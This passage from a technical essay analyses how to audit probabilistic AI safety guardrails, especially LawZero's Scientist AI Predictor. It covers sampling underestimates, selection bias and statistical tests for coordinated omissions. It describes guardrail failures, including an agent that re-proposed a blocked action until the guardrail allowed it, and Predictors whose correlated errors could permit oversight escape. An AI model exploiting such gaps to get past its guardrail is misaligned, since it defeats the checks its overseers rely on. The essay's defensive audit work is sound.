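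To detect this, the auditor repeats the estimate many times with different numbers of draws and looks at the median and the verdicts. For the three theories, with a threshold of 1 percent, the results would be:

| Draws per estimate | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Runs that wrongly allow the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.33% | 0.13% | 67% |
| 50 | 1.33% | 1.33% | 36% |
| 100 | 1.33% | 1.33% | 40% |
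| 500 | 1.33% | 1.33% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1.33% | 1.33% | 10% |

An auditor who checked only the mean would find nothing wrong. The error rate rises slightly between 50 and 100 draws because one appearance of the third theory in 100 draws no longer raises the estimate above the threshold.

The spread of the draws within a single run doesn't reveal the underestimate either. In a typical run that misses the third theory, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would be about 0.08 to 0.18 percent, which looks precise but is far below 1.33 percent. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same problem in importance sampling, where practitioners often use the sample variance to judge whether they have enough samples. The estimate can be much too low even when the variance looks well behaved.

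*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates an earlier theorem about how many samples are enough. The critical number is roughly e raised to the KL divergence between the ideal distribution for estimating the rare event and the distribution the program samples from. With far fewer samples, the estimate is very likely to be far too low, because the samples that carry most of the probability have not come up yet. For the three theories, the ideal distribution draws the third theory 90 percent of the time, and its KL divergence from the posterior is about 3.2. The critical number is therefore about 25, so twenty draws are slightly too few. In practice the auditor can't calculate this number, because it depends on theories that may not have come up.

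More draws also can't add information that the data lack. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) found that estimates of rare-event probabilities from limited data tended to be too low when the data came from heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are relatively common. In one comparison, estimates for heavy-tailed problems needed a million observations to do about as well as estimates for light-tailed problems did with a thousand. A guardrail whose records include few disasters could similarly underestimate risk, and taking more draws might not change its estimates.

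### Comparing predicted and observed harms

To check the guardrail's estimates against what really happened, the auditor gives it past actions with the outcomes hidden and adds up the probabilities of harm it assigns. The sum is the number of harms the guardrail predicts, even if the probabilities differ between actions. If it assigns 0.001 to each of 10,000 actions, it predicts 10 harms. If 20 happened, the estimates were probably about half what they should have been.

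Chance limits what such a comparison can show. If the actions are independent and each risk is small, the number of harms roughly follows a Poisson distribution. Suppose the auditor raises an alarm only when a correct guardrail would have at most a 5 percent chance of so many harms. With 10 predicted harms, that means 16 or more. If the estimates are half what they should be, the expected number is 20, and the count reaches 16 about 84 percent of the time. So detecting a twofold underestimate with about 80 percent power takes roughly 10 predicted harms:

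| How many times too low | Predicted harms needed | Number of actions if each is rated at 0.001 | Harms that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 30,000 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 10,000 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1,100 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 300 | 2 |

Large errors are much easier to detect than small ones. But for actions rated as having a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, detecting even a twofold underestimate would take a million past cases.

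The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Without the third theory, the guardrail estimates an action's risk at 0.13 percent when the full estimate is 1.33 percent, a tenfold difference that about 230 such actions should reveal. This holds if the actions are updates from 230 different vendors, each with its own 2 percent chance of being compromised. If all 230 come from one vendor, they are little more than a single test, because there is a 98 percent chance that the vendor is not compromised, in which case the record will look normal however many updates it includes.

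Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel out. Suppose the guardrail estimates a 0.001 probability of harm for each of 10,000 actions. The true probability is 0.0005 for 9,000 of them and 0.0055 for the other 1,000, which all involve outside vendors. The guardrail predicts 10 harms, and about 10 happen. An auditor who splits the cases by type of action would see about five or six harms among the vendor actions, where the guardrail predicted one. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, because with enough groups, some will probably look bad by chance. Each group also needs enough predicted harms, so splitting the cases into more groups requires more data.

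Undetected harm weakens the comparison further. If investigators recognize only half the harms, a risk estimate that is half what it should be will appear accurate.

### Blocked actions have no outcomes

Once a guardrail is in use, the auditor sees outcomes only for the actions it allows. This shrinks the sample and biases it toward actions whose risk the guardrail underestimated. Suppose 1,000 actions each carry a 1.2 percent risk of harm, and random errors lead the guardrail to rate half of them at 0.6 percent and half at 1.8 percent. Its estimates are correct on average. With a 1 percent threshold, it blocks every action it overrated and allows every action it underrated. It predicts 3 harms among the 500 allowed actions, but about 6 happen.

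*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes how, when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold, the estimate tends to be too high. Similarly, a guardrail allows an action because its estimated harm is below a threshold, so that estimate tends to be too low.

The comparison for allowed actions shows how much riskier those actions are than the guardrail estimated, but not whether its estimates are too low in general. To find that out, the auditor needs outcomes for the kinds of actions that the guardrail would block. Records from before the guardrail existed may help, although people were already turning down actions that looked dangerous. The auditor could also run blocked actions in a simulator or release a small random share of them, but should only release actions whose possible harm is minor and reversible.

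### Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate

Selection has a stronger effect when an agent offers several plans and the system picks the one with the lowest estimated harm. LawZero's 2026 design, by Bengio and colleagues, permits something similar when several different predictions could each come true if released, which is possible because releasing a prediction can change what it predicts. The surrounding software may then choose the prediction with the lowest predicted harm, as long as the rule is explicit and audited.

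*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to be worth less than estimated. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate happens to be too high. If the options have equal true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten (Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*).

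Ben-Haim also gives a short proof, which works for harm with the inequalities reversed. The chosen plan has the lowest estimated risk, so its estimate is no higher than the truly safest plan's, and its true risk is no lower. Its signed error therefore can't be higher than the safest plan's, which averages zero, so the chosen plan's average signed error is zero or negative.

Suppose an agent offers ten plans, each with a true risk of 1.2 percent, and the guardrail's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. With the threshold at 1 percent, a single plan passes about 16 percent of the time. At least one of the ten passes about 82 percent of the time, and the lowest of the ten estimates averages 0.89 percent.

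The effect shrinks when the options really differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the estimate for the chosen option is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22, but corrected it in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation. The effect also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. If all ten plans rely on one vendor and the guardrail has no hypothesis about that vendor, the ten estimates will tend to be too low together, so picking the lowest adds less error.

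*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the choice itself may be fine and that only the estimate of its value is too optimistic. This is less reassuring for a guardrail, because even if the plan with the lowest risk estimate may well be the best of the ten, the guardrail also has to decide whether that plan is safe enough to allow, and it does so by comparing the optimistic estimate with a threshold.

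An agent that can revise a blocked action and try again has a similar advantage. In one case from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, an agent in a simulated kitchen proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The simulator didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the guardrail's prediction model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold, although the strip was still on. The guardrail allowed the action, which failed the safety check.

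Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior. If the true risks of such plans average 1.2 percent and vary about as much as the guardrail's errors do, the estimate and the prior average should get equal weight. An estimate of 0.9 percent then becomes 1.05 percent, and the guardrail blocks the plan. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. If a guardrail's prior left out sabotage, it would pull the estimates toward the wrong average.

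Other methods correct the estimate after the choice. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed estimates and confidence intervals in *Inference on Winners* that remain valid for an option selected because it looked best. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies when and how to correct for this selection bias in randomized experiments. A guardrail can more simply estimate the chosen plan's risk again with fresh draws. This removes the bias from unlucky sampling, but not errors that every run shares, such as those from a hypothesis the generator can't propose.

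Auditors can make the same mistake in the other direction. If an auditor inserts ten hypotheses that have no real effect and reports only the largest rise, that rise will average 1.54 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise. The auditor should repeat the test on that hypothesis before reporting a number.

### Epistemic caution

LawZero's 2026 paper defines a standard for avoiding unjustified confidence, which it calls epistemic caution. Bengio and colleagues choose a level ρ between 0 and 1 and count the Predictor's answer to a question as a failure in either of two cases:

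- The Predictor's probability is below ρ/2, but the exact posterior is above ρ.
- The Predictor's probability is above 1 − ρ/2, but the exact posterior is below 1 − ρ.

The Predictor is epistemically cautious at level ρ if the share of questions it fails on in use goes to zero as training computation increases. With ρ at 1 percent, an estimate of 0.13 percent is a failure when the exact posterior is 1.33 percent.

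Some harmful errors don't count as failures at a given level ρ. If the guardrail estimates a risk of 0.6 percent when the posterior is 5 percent, a threshold of 1 percent lets the action through. This isn't a failure when ρ is 1 percent, because the estimate is above half of ρ, which is 0.5 percent. It is a failure when ρ is 2 percent, because the estimate is then below half of ρ, so an auditor should check several levels.

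The paper's proof that the Predictor becomes epistemically cautious with enough training depends mostly on the assumption that the share of questions where the Predictor differs from the posterior by more than a fixed amount, however small, goes to zero. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2, so the share of failures goes to zero too. In a realistic setting nobody can calculate the exact posterior, so an auditor would have to rely on small worlds and on indirect evidence such as insertion tests.

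The definition also weights each question by how often it comes up. The paper acknowledges that after a finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. For a guardrail, these could be the questions that matter most. Compare two guardrails that each answer a million questions, with losses measured in needless blocks:

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
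| Failures | 1,000, on printer updates | 100, on pump updates |
| Share of all questions | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss per failure | 0.01 | 50 |
| Total expected loss | 10 | 5,000 |

Guardrail B fails a tenth as often as A, but its failures cause 500 times as much harm. An auditor should therefore report failures separately for high-stakes actions, or weight each failure by its expected loss, as decision-weighted coverage does for omissions.

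Failures that were rare in testing can also become common in use, if an agent learns to propose the actions that the guardrail underrates.

### Accuracy and missed risks in current guardrails

Some evidence on risk prediction comes from guardrails built on language models. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested seven prediction models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained to simulate agents' environments. It used two test environments, HarnessAudit, where agents do digital office work under rules about tools, data and access, and IS-Bench, where they do simulated household tasks. It reports results for five of the models in each environment.

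The researchers gave the prediction model the history of a recorded run up to some point, plus the agent's proposed next action. The model had to predict whether an action would be risky and which safety rules it would break. Horizon 1 was the proposed action, horizon 2 was the action after it, and so on, up to horizon 6 in HarnessAudit and horizon 3 in IS-Bench. They also varied how much the model knew about the safety rules, and whether it predicted the later step directly or worked through the steps in between.

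They measured accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, and risk recall, the share of risky actions that the model flagged. The two can differ widely when most actions are safe. If 20 actions out of 1,000 are risky, a model that flags nothing has 98 percent accuracy and zero recall.

The prediction models often combined fairly high accuracy with low recall. For several of them, recall dropped sharply after horizon 1 while accuracy stayed fairly stable. However, Qwen-AgentWorld's recall fell comparatively little when it predicted directly, and some models recovered at later horizons in IS-Bench. In the appendix results, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall on HarnessAudit at every later horizon than at horizon 1, under all four combinations of rules and prediction method. With the full rules at horizon 6, working through the steps gave higher accuracy than predicting directly but lower recall,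 so choosing the method by accuracy would have meant choosing the one that missed more risks.

Low recall doesn't prove that a model's risk estimates are too low. The researchers scored each forecast against what the agent went on to do in one recorded run. If the evidence supports a 20 percent chance that the fourth action will be risky, a perfect forecaster who must answer yes or no will say no every time and catch none of the risky cases. Some of the drop at longer horizons may come from this kind of uncertainty. To separate it from downward bias, the researchers would need to collect probabilities and compare their sum with the number of risky actions.

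The study also shows why an auditor can't rely on the safety of the whole system as a measure of its risk estimates. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the predictions, so that the guardrail treated actions it had predicted to be risky as safe, and the other way around. On HarnessAudit, where scores run from 0 to 100, the results were:

| Agent | Guardrail | Safety score | Task completion score |
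|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| | Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| | Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 |
| | Normal predictions | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| | Reversed predictions | 87.4 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| | Normal predictions | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| | Reversed predictions | 100.0 | 4.7 |

All three agents got their highest safety scores with the reversed predictions. This is probably because the models normally predicted that most actions were safe, so the reversed guardrail blocked most actions, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. The problem is visible in the completion scores here, but a less extreme guardrail could get a good safety score by blocking many harmless actions while still underestimating the risk of dangerous ones.

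In another experiment, the researchers replaced the predictions with the results of running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and agents still broke rules later in their tasks. Bengio and colleagues raise the related concern that small risks can add up under their own Guardrail. They therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence of actions as a separate condition that someone has to check or assume, even under the exact posterior.

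## Telling coordinated omissions from scattered ones

Errors that do little damage one at a time can let a harmful plan through if they all favor it. Suppose two guardrails each wrongly approve 1 percent of dangerous actions. The first makes its errors at random, while the second approves every dangerous action that helps one vendor and blocks all the others. If each error understates the risk by the same amount, the two guardrails have the same average bias.

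Now suppose that sabotaging a town's water takes five separate actions, each of which a guardrail should block. The first guardrail approves all five with a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The second approves all five whenever the plan helps the vendor. If one plan in a hundred does, the second guardrail lets through 1 percent of plans, 100 million times as many as the first. (These numbers are invented, as are those for the audits below.)

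Omissions are coordinated if together they favor one outcome, and scattered if they don't. Coordination doesn't require intention. For example, training might have pushed the generator toward protecting a vendor, or the training data might contain very little about that vendor. An average can't distinguish a guardrail with coordinated omissions from one with scattered omissions, so the auditor has to check which actions the omissions affect and whom they help.

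### LawZero's safety argument

LawZero's July 2026 theorem is about coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, such as an AI system escaping human oversight or one actor gaining too much power. A Predictor would permit such a harm only if it underestimated the danger many times, or by a very large amount, in ways that fit together.

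Few Predictors would do this by chance. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares it to winning at Go with random moves. If 1 move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves, the chance of winning is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues does a similar calculation for a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Suppose a severe harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversation turns with each of 100 users. If 1 percent of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that would make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper gives this figure only for a sense of scale, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

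Dangerous Predictors also have to be rare at every level of training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the exact posterior. Training lowers the loss, so it wouldn't help if dangerous Predictors were rare among random networks but common among accurate ones. The theorem therefore divides the range of losses into narrow bands and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random.
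- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a band.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. At any step, the dangerous fraction within each band is at most the product of these two bounds, C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't be higher.

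Showing that the product is small is the hard part. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice, and that nobody has formally shown that R_shell is small for any specific scenario. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

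The case for a small C_bad depends on consequence-invariant training, in which the Predictor learns from how well it explains a fixed body of data and never from the effects of its answers. Bengio explained the reason in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, recorded on April 16, 2026. Rewarding an AI for accurate predictions in the future could favor false answers now if those answers led people to give it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. In the 2025 talk, Bengio ruled out both actual and anticipated feedback from the world.

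The theorem also assumes a neutral prior and data that nobody has selected to produce a harmful result. A weaker result in the paper doesn't require the assumption about C_bad. It shows that with unlimited training, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior and becomes as safe as that posterior, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a Predictor partway through training.

An audit still has to look for accidental one-off mistakes and for hazards that the exact posterior fails to predict, because the theorem rules out neither. The theorem measures danger using that posterior, so a Predictor that fails to predict the same hazards counts as safe.

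### One omission, many underestimates

The chatbot calculation treats 10,000 errors as independent, but a single omission can cause all of them. If the Explainer never generates the hypothesis that a certain vendor has been compromised, and the Predictor doesn't recover the missing risk, the Guardrail will underestimate the danger of every update from that vendor. If 1 percent of Predictors have this gap, that 1 percent will make all the errors. Whether those Predictors count as dangerous depends on how likely the gap is to lead to harm.

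The theorem allows for this, since R_shell is the actual fraction of dangerous Predictors, however their errors arise. But the argument that R_shell is tiny is weaker. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues count the "effective number of independent harm-relevant deviations" that a harm requires, and one missing hypothesis could make that number small. They also warn that dangerous Predictors may be less rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. Omitting a hypothesis about a rare event could be such an error, because ordinary data would fit almost as well without it.

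### Published criticism

Some published work gives reasons to doubt that C_bad is small. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that limits on models, data and optimization guarantee systematic deviations from the intended objective. Their argument isn't specific to LawZero. The theorem already allows for deviations, so they are a problem for it only if they tend to favor a harm.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) suggests how that could happen. It reviews a learning theory which predicts that training sometimes produces a simpler, less accurate model instead of a more complex, accurate one, and argues that this can lead to dangerous solutions. A world without hidden attackers is simpler to describe than a world with them. If training tends to produce Predictors that leave attackers out, C_bad could be large even though nothing in training rewards harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute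 (AISI) lists among its research questions how the choice of optimizer and architecture affects what training finds.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether anything the optimizer responds to, such as gradients, predicts which Predictors are dangerous among those with similar losses. If it does, training could accidentally favor the dangerous ones. They also concede that a network might contain beliefs it can't express in words, which the Explainer would never reveal. But they argue that a hidden goal would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors to do harm, so the rarity argument would still apply.

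The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failures as AI that pursues goals. This is an objection to the wider proposal, not to the theorem.

The guarantee may not apply to the first guardrails. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it requires training from scratch and wouldn't hold for a fine-tuned existing model. Early versions probably won't meet all the conditions, though Bengio expects them to be fine. Unlike a random network, an existing model may already have learned coordinated patterns from human writing. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that recording text as something a person said keeps the Predictor from imitating deceptive patterns, but a fine-tuned model would have learned from ordinary text first. Operators of these early guardrails would have to rely more on audits.

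### Testing whether omissions cluster

Bengio and colleagues write that intention is hard to establish but can be recognized statistically, because it reliably produces outcomes that undirected behavior would almost never reach. An auditor can look for a similar pattern in the omissions. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a Scientist AI, but the statistical methods are standard.

Before the audit, the auditor writes down which groups of actions to check, such as actions that help a particular vendor or actions that make it harder for people to inspect or shut down an AI system. People who don't know where the omissions are then sort the actions into these groups.

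Suppose the auditor examines 1,000 actions, of which 200 help one vendor, and finds omissions in 20. If omissions have nothing to do with who benefits, about 4 of the 20 should fall among the vendor's actions. Treating the omissions as independent, the chances of larger numbers are:

| Omissions that help the vendor | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 6 | 20% |
| 8 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 12 | 0.01% |

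Twelve or more would therefore occur about once in 10,000 audits.

These chances apply only to a group chosen in advance. If the auditor checks 50 groups of this size after seeing the results, and the groups are roughly independent, the chance that at least one has eight or more omissions is about 80 percent. A count of 12 would still be surprising, because the chance that at least one group has 12 or more is about 0.5 percent.

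With only 20 omissions, the test can miss a real pattern. If each omission has a 40 percent chance of involving the vendor's actions, twice what it should be, the count reaches eight only 58 percent of the time. With 100 omissions, the auditor would almost always detect a pattern that strong.

Counting also doesn't show whether the omissions work together. Five out of 20 is an ordinary number, but those five might lead the guardrail to approve successive steps of one harmful plan. The auditor should also run the guardrail on whole sequences of actions, with and without the missing hypotheses, and compare the results.

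### Innocent causes of a cluster

The way the auditor selects actions can create a cluster. In the earlier example of an audit divided into three groups, 5 percent of the audited approvals near the threshold were wrongful, compared with 2 percent of the high-stakes ones and 1 percent of the rest. If 160 of a vendor's 200 audited actions were near the threshold and 20 were in each of the other groups, the auditor should expect 8.6 wrongful approvals from that vendor. An estimate based only on the vendor's share of the audits would be 5.2.

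Some omissions may share a cause. Suppose ten of the 12 omissions that help the vendor come from one missing hypothesis, and every other omission comes from a different one. Then only three missing hypotheses help the vendor and eight do not. If each hypothesis has a one in five chance of helping the vendor, three or more of the 11 would do so about 38 percent of the time. The auditor should report both the number of omissions and the number of distinct missing hypotheses, because merging the ten omissions removes the false alarm but could hide a single gap that does a lot of damage.

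Gaps in the data are probably the most common innocent cause. The vendor might be new, so the generator had few incident reports to learn from. In the example, omissions affect 6 percent of the vendor's actions and 1 percent of everyone else's. The auditor can check the rate for other new vendors with equally thin records. If it is also about 6 percent, lack of data is a good explanation. The auditor could then give the generator the missing records and see whether the omissions disappear.

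Another clue is whether the missing hypotheses mostly predict harm. A generator that has little information about a vendor should miss some reassuring hypotheses as well as alarming ones. If it misses 12 hypotheses that predict harm from the vendor's actions and only one that predicts safety, lack of information is a weaker explanation. But a generator usually misses fewer reassuring hypotheses anyway, since they tend to have more weight, so the auditor should compare the ratio with the ratios for similar vendors.

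The auditor can also present the same update twice, changing only the vendor's name. If the generator proposes the hypothesis of tampering for one vendor but not the other, the name caused the difference. That difference could still be justified if the two vendors have different safety records.

A cluster of omissions with an innocent cause still needs repair, because the second guardrail in the opening example would be just as dangerous if a lack of data had caused its errors. More data should fix that problem, but if the auditor has ruled out innocent causes for a cluster, there is reason to doubt the training itself.

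### Choosing a checkpoint by its audit results

Training produces a series of saved versions of the Predictor, called checkpoints, and the developers have to choose one. If they audit ten checkpoints and pick the one with the highest decision-weighted coverage, they may violate LawZero's design. Requirement 3.36 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues, which explicitly covers checkpoints, rules out selecting a Predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired downstream consequences" of deploying its answers.

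Taken literally, the rule forbids this choice, because decision weights are predictions of the losses that follow from deployment. The paper also says that checkpoint selection should depend only on measurements derived from the fixed training data, but an audit brings in outside experts and later incidents. In practice, if the developers keep discarding checkpoints that fail and continue training from those that pass, they add the kind of signal that the safety argument depends on excluding.

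On a more permissive reading, the audit only measures accuracy. The stakes determine which questions the auditor asks, but the right answer to each is still the exact posterior, whatever outcome anyone prefers. This defense works only if the score penalizes overestimates as well as underestimates. If it counts only missed harms, a Predictor that exaggerates every risk gets a perfect score, and the developers would be selecting for a consequence, namely more blocked actions.

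Requirement 5.17, "Safety-query coverage" (called uniform safety coverage elsewhere in the paper), gives the permissive reading some support. The training loss is a weighted average over questions, and the requirement reserves a minimum share of the weight, τ_s, for questions about harm. These must include every question whose released answer could change the probability of the specified harm. So the design lets the possibility of harm affect which questions count in training.

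The requirement also limits how the weights can vary, using the paper's formal definition of consequence-invariance. Training is consequence-invariant if its updates to the Predictor stay the same when future outcomes are relabeled in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged.

In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the released prediction influences the direction. Swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged. A Predictor that respects this symmetry can't always steer the number toward 5, because it would have to steer just as strongly toward −5. It could still steer toward 0, which the swap doesn't change, and the paper acknowledges this gap.

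Under Requirement 5.17, two questions must have the same weight if a relabeling of this kind turns one into the other. Weights based on how bad an outcome is could break this condition if a relabeling swaps a disaster with something harmless. The requirement also sets only a total, so it doesn't guarantee that training covers every hazard evenly. If τ_s is 5 percent, questions about pump wear could take up nearly all of it and questions about sabotage almost none. The requirement governs the training loss, but not the developers' later choice among checkpoints.

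Requirement 5.19 is more flexible. For selection steps outside the Predictor, such as deciding whether to release an answer, it allows explicit, audited criteria, including fixed sets of tests and the Predictor's own harm estimates. But choosing a checkpoint means choosing the Predictor itself, so this permission doesn't clearly apply.

The theorem can be used to estimate how much choosing among a few checkpoints could increase the risk, though the paper doesn't include this calculation. If the bound holds for each of ten checkpoints, the probability that at least one is dangerous is at most ten times the bound. The probability that the developers choose a dangerous one can't be higher than that, whatever rule they use. For example, a bound of one in a million would become one in 100,000. This works only if the audit results never affect the training that produces the ten checkpoints.

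Choosing once among a few checkpoints therefore seems tolerable, even if it breaks the letter of Requirement 3.36. A more cautious developer would choose a checkpoint using the fixed training data and use the audit only to accept or reject it. Each rejection is also a choice, so the developer should report how many checkpoints failed the audit. The paper lets developers add post-deployment observations to the data for a later training run as ordinary records, and they could add confirmed incidents from an audit in the same way.

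### Who should run the audit

Deciding whether a cluster of omissions is innocent takes judgment, and the people who built the guardrail have a reason to prefer an innocent explanation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio suspected that groupthink develops in any organization and said that everyone wants to feel good about their work, "including me". He was explaining why AI companies may be too optimistic, but the point applies equally to LawZero. An outside auditor should therefore define the groups and judge the explanations, while the developers supply the records and access to the system. The auditor also shouldn't have a stake in any of the groups, as a rival vendor would.

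The models used in the audit also need to be independent of the Predictor. Because the Guardrail is the Predictor, a coordinated pattern of errors could affect both its answers and its estimates of harm. In the interview, Wiblin said that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and asked why a company that doesn't trust a model would trust it to monitor itself. Bengio agreed. Similarly, if the Predictor gives a missing hypothesis a low probability, that isn't independent evidence that the omission is harmless.

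*AI Safety* recommends independent checks alongside a Scientist AI. These would help most against coordinated omissions if they didn't use the guardrail's estimates. For example, a rule that two engineers must approve any change to the pumps gives little extra protection if both engineers just go by the guardrail's score.
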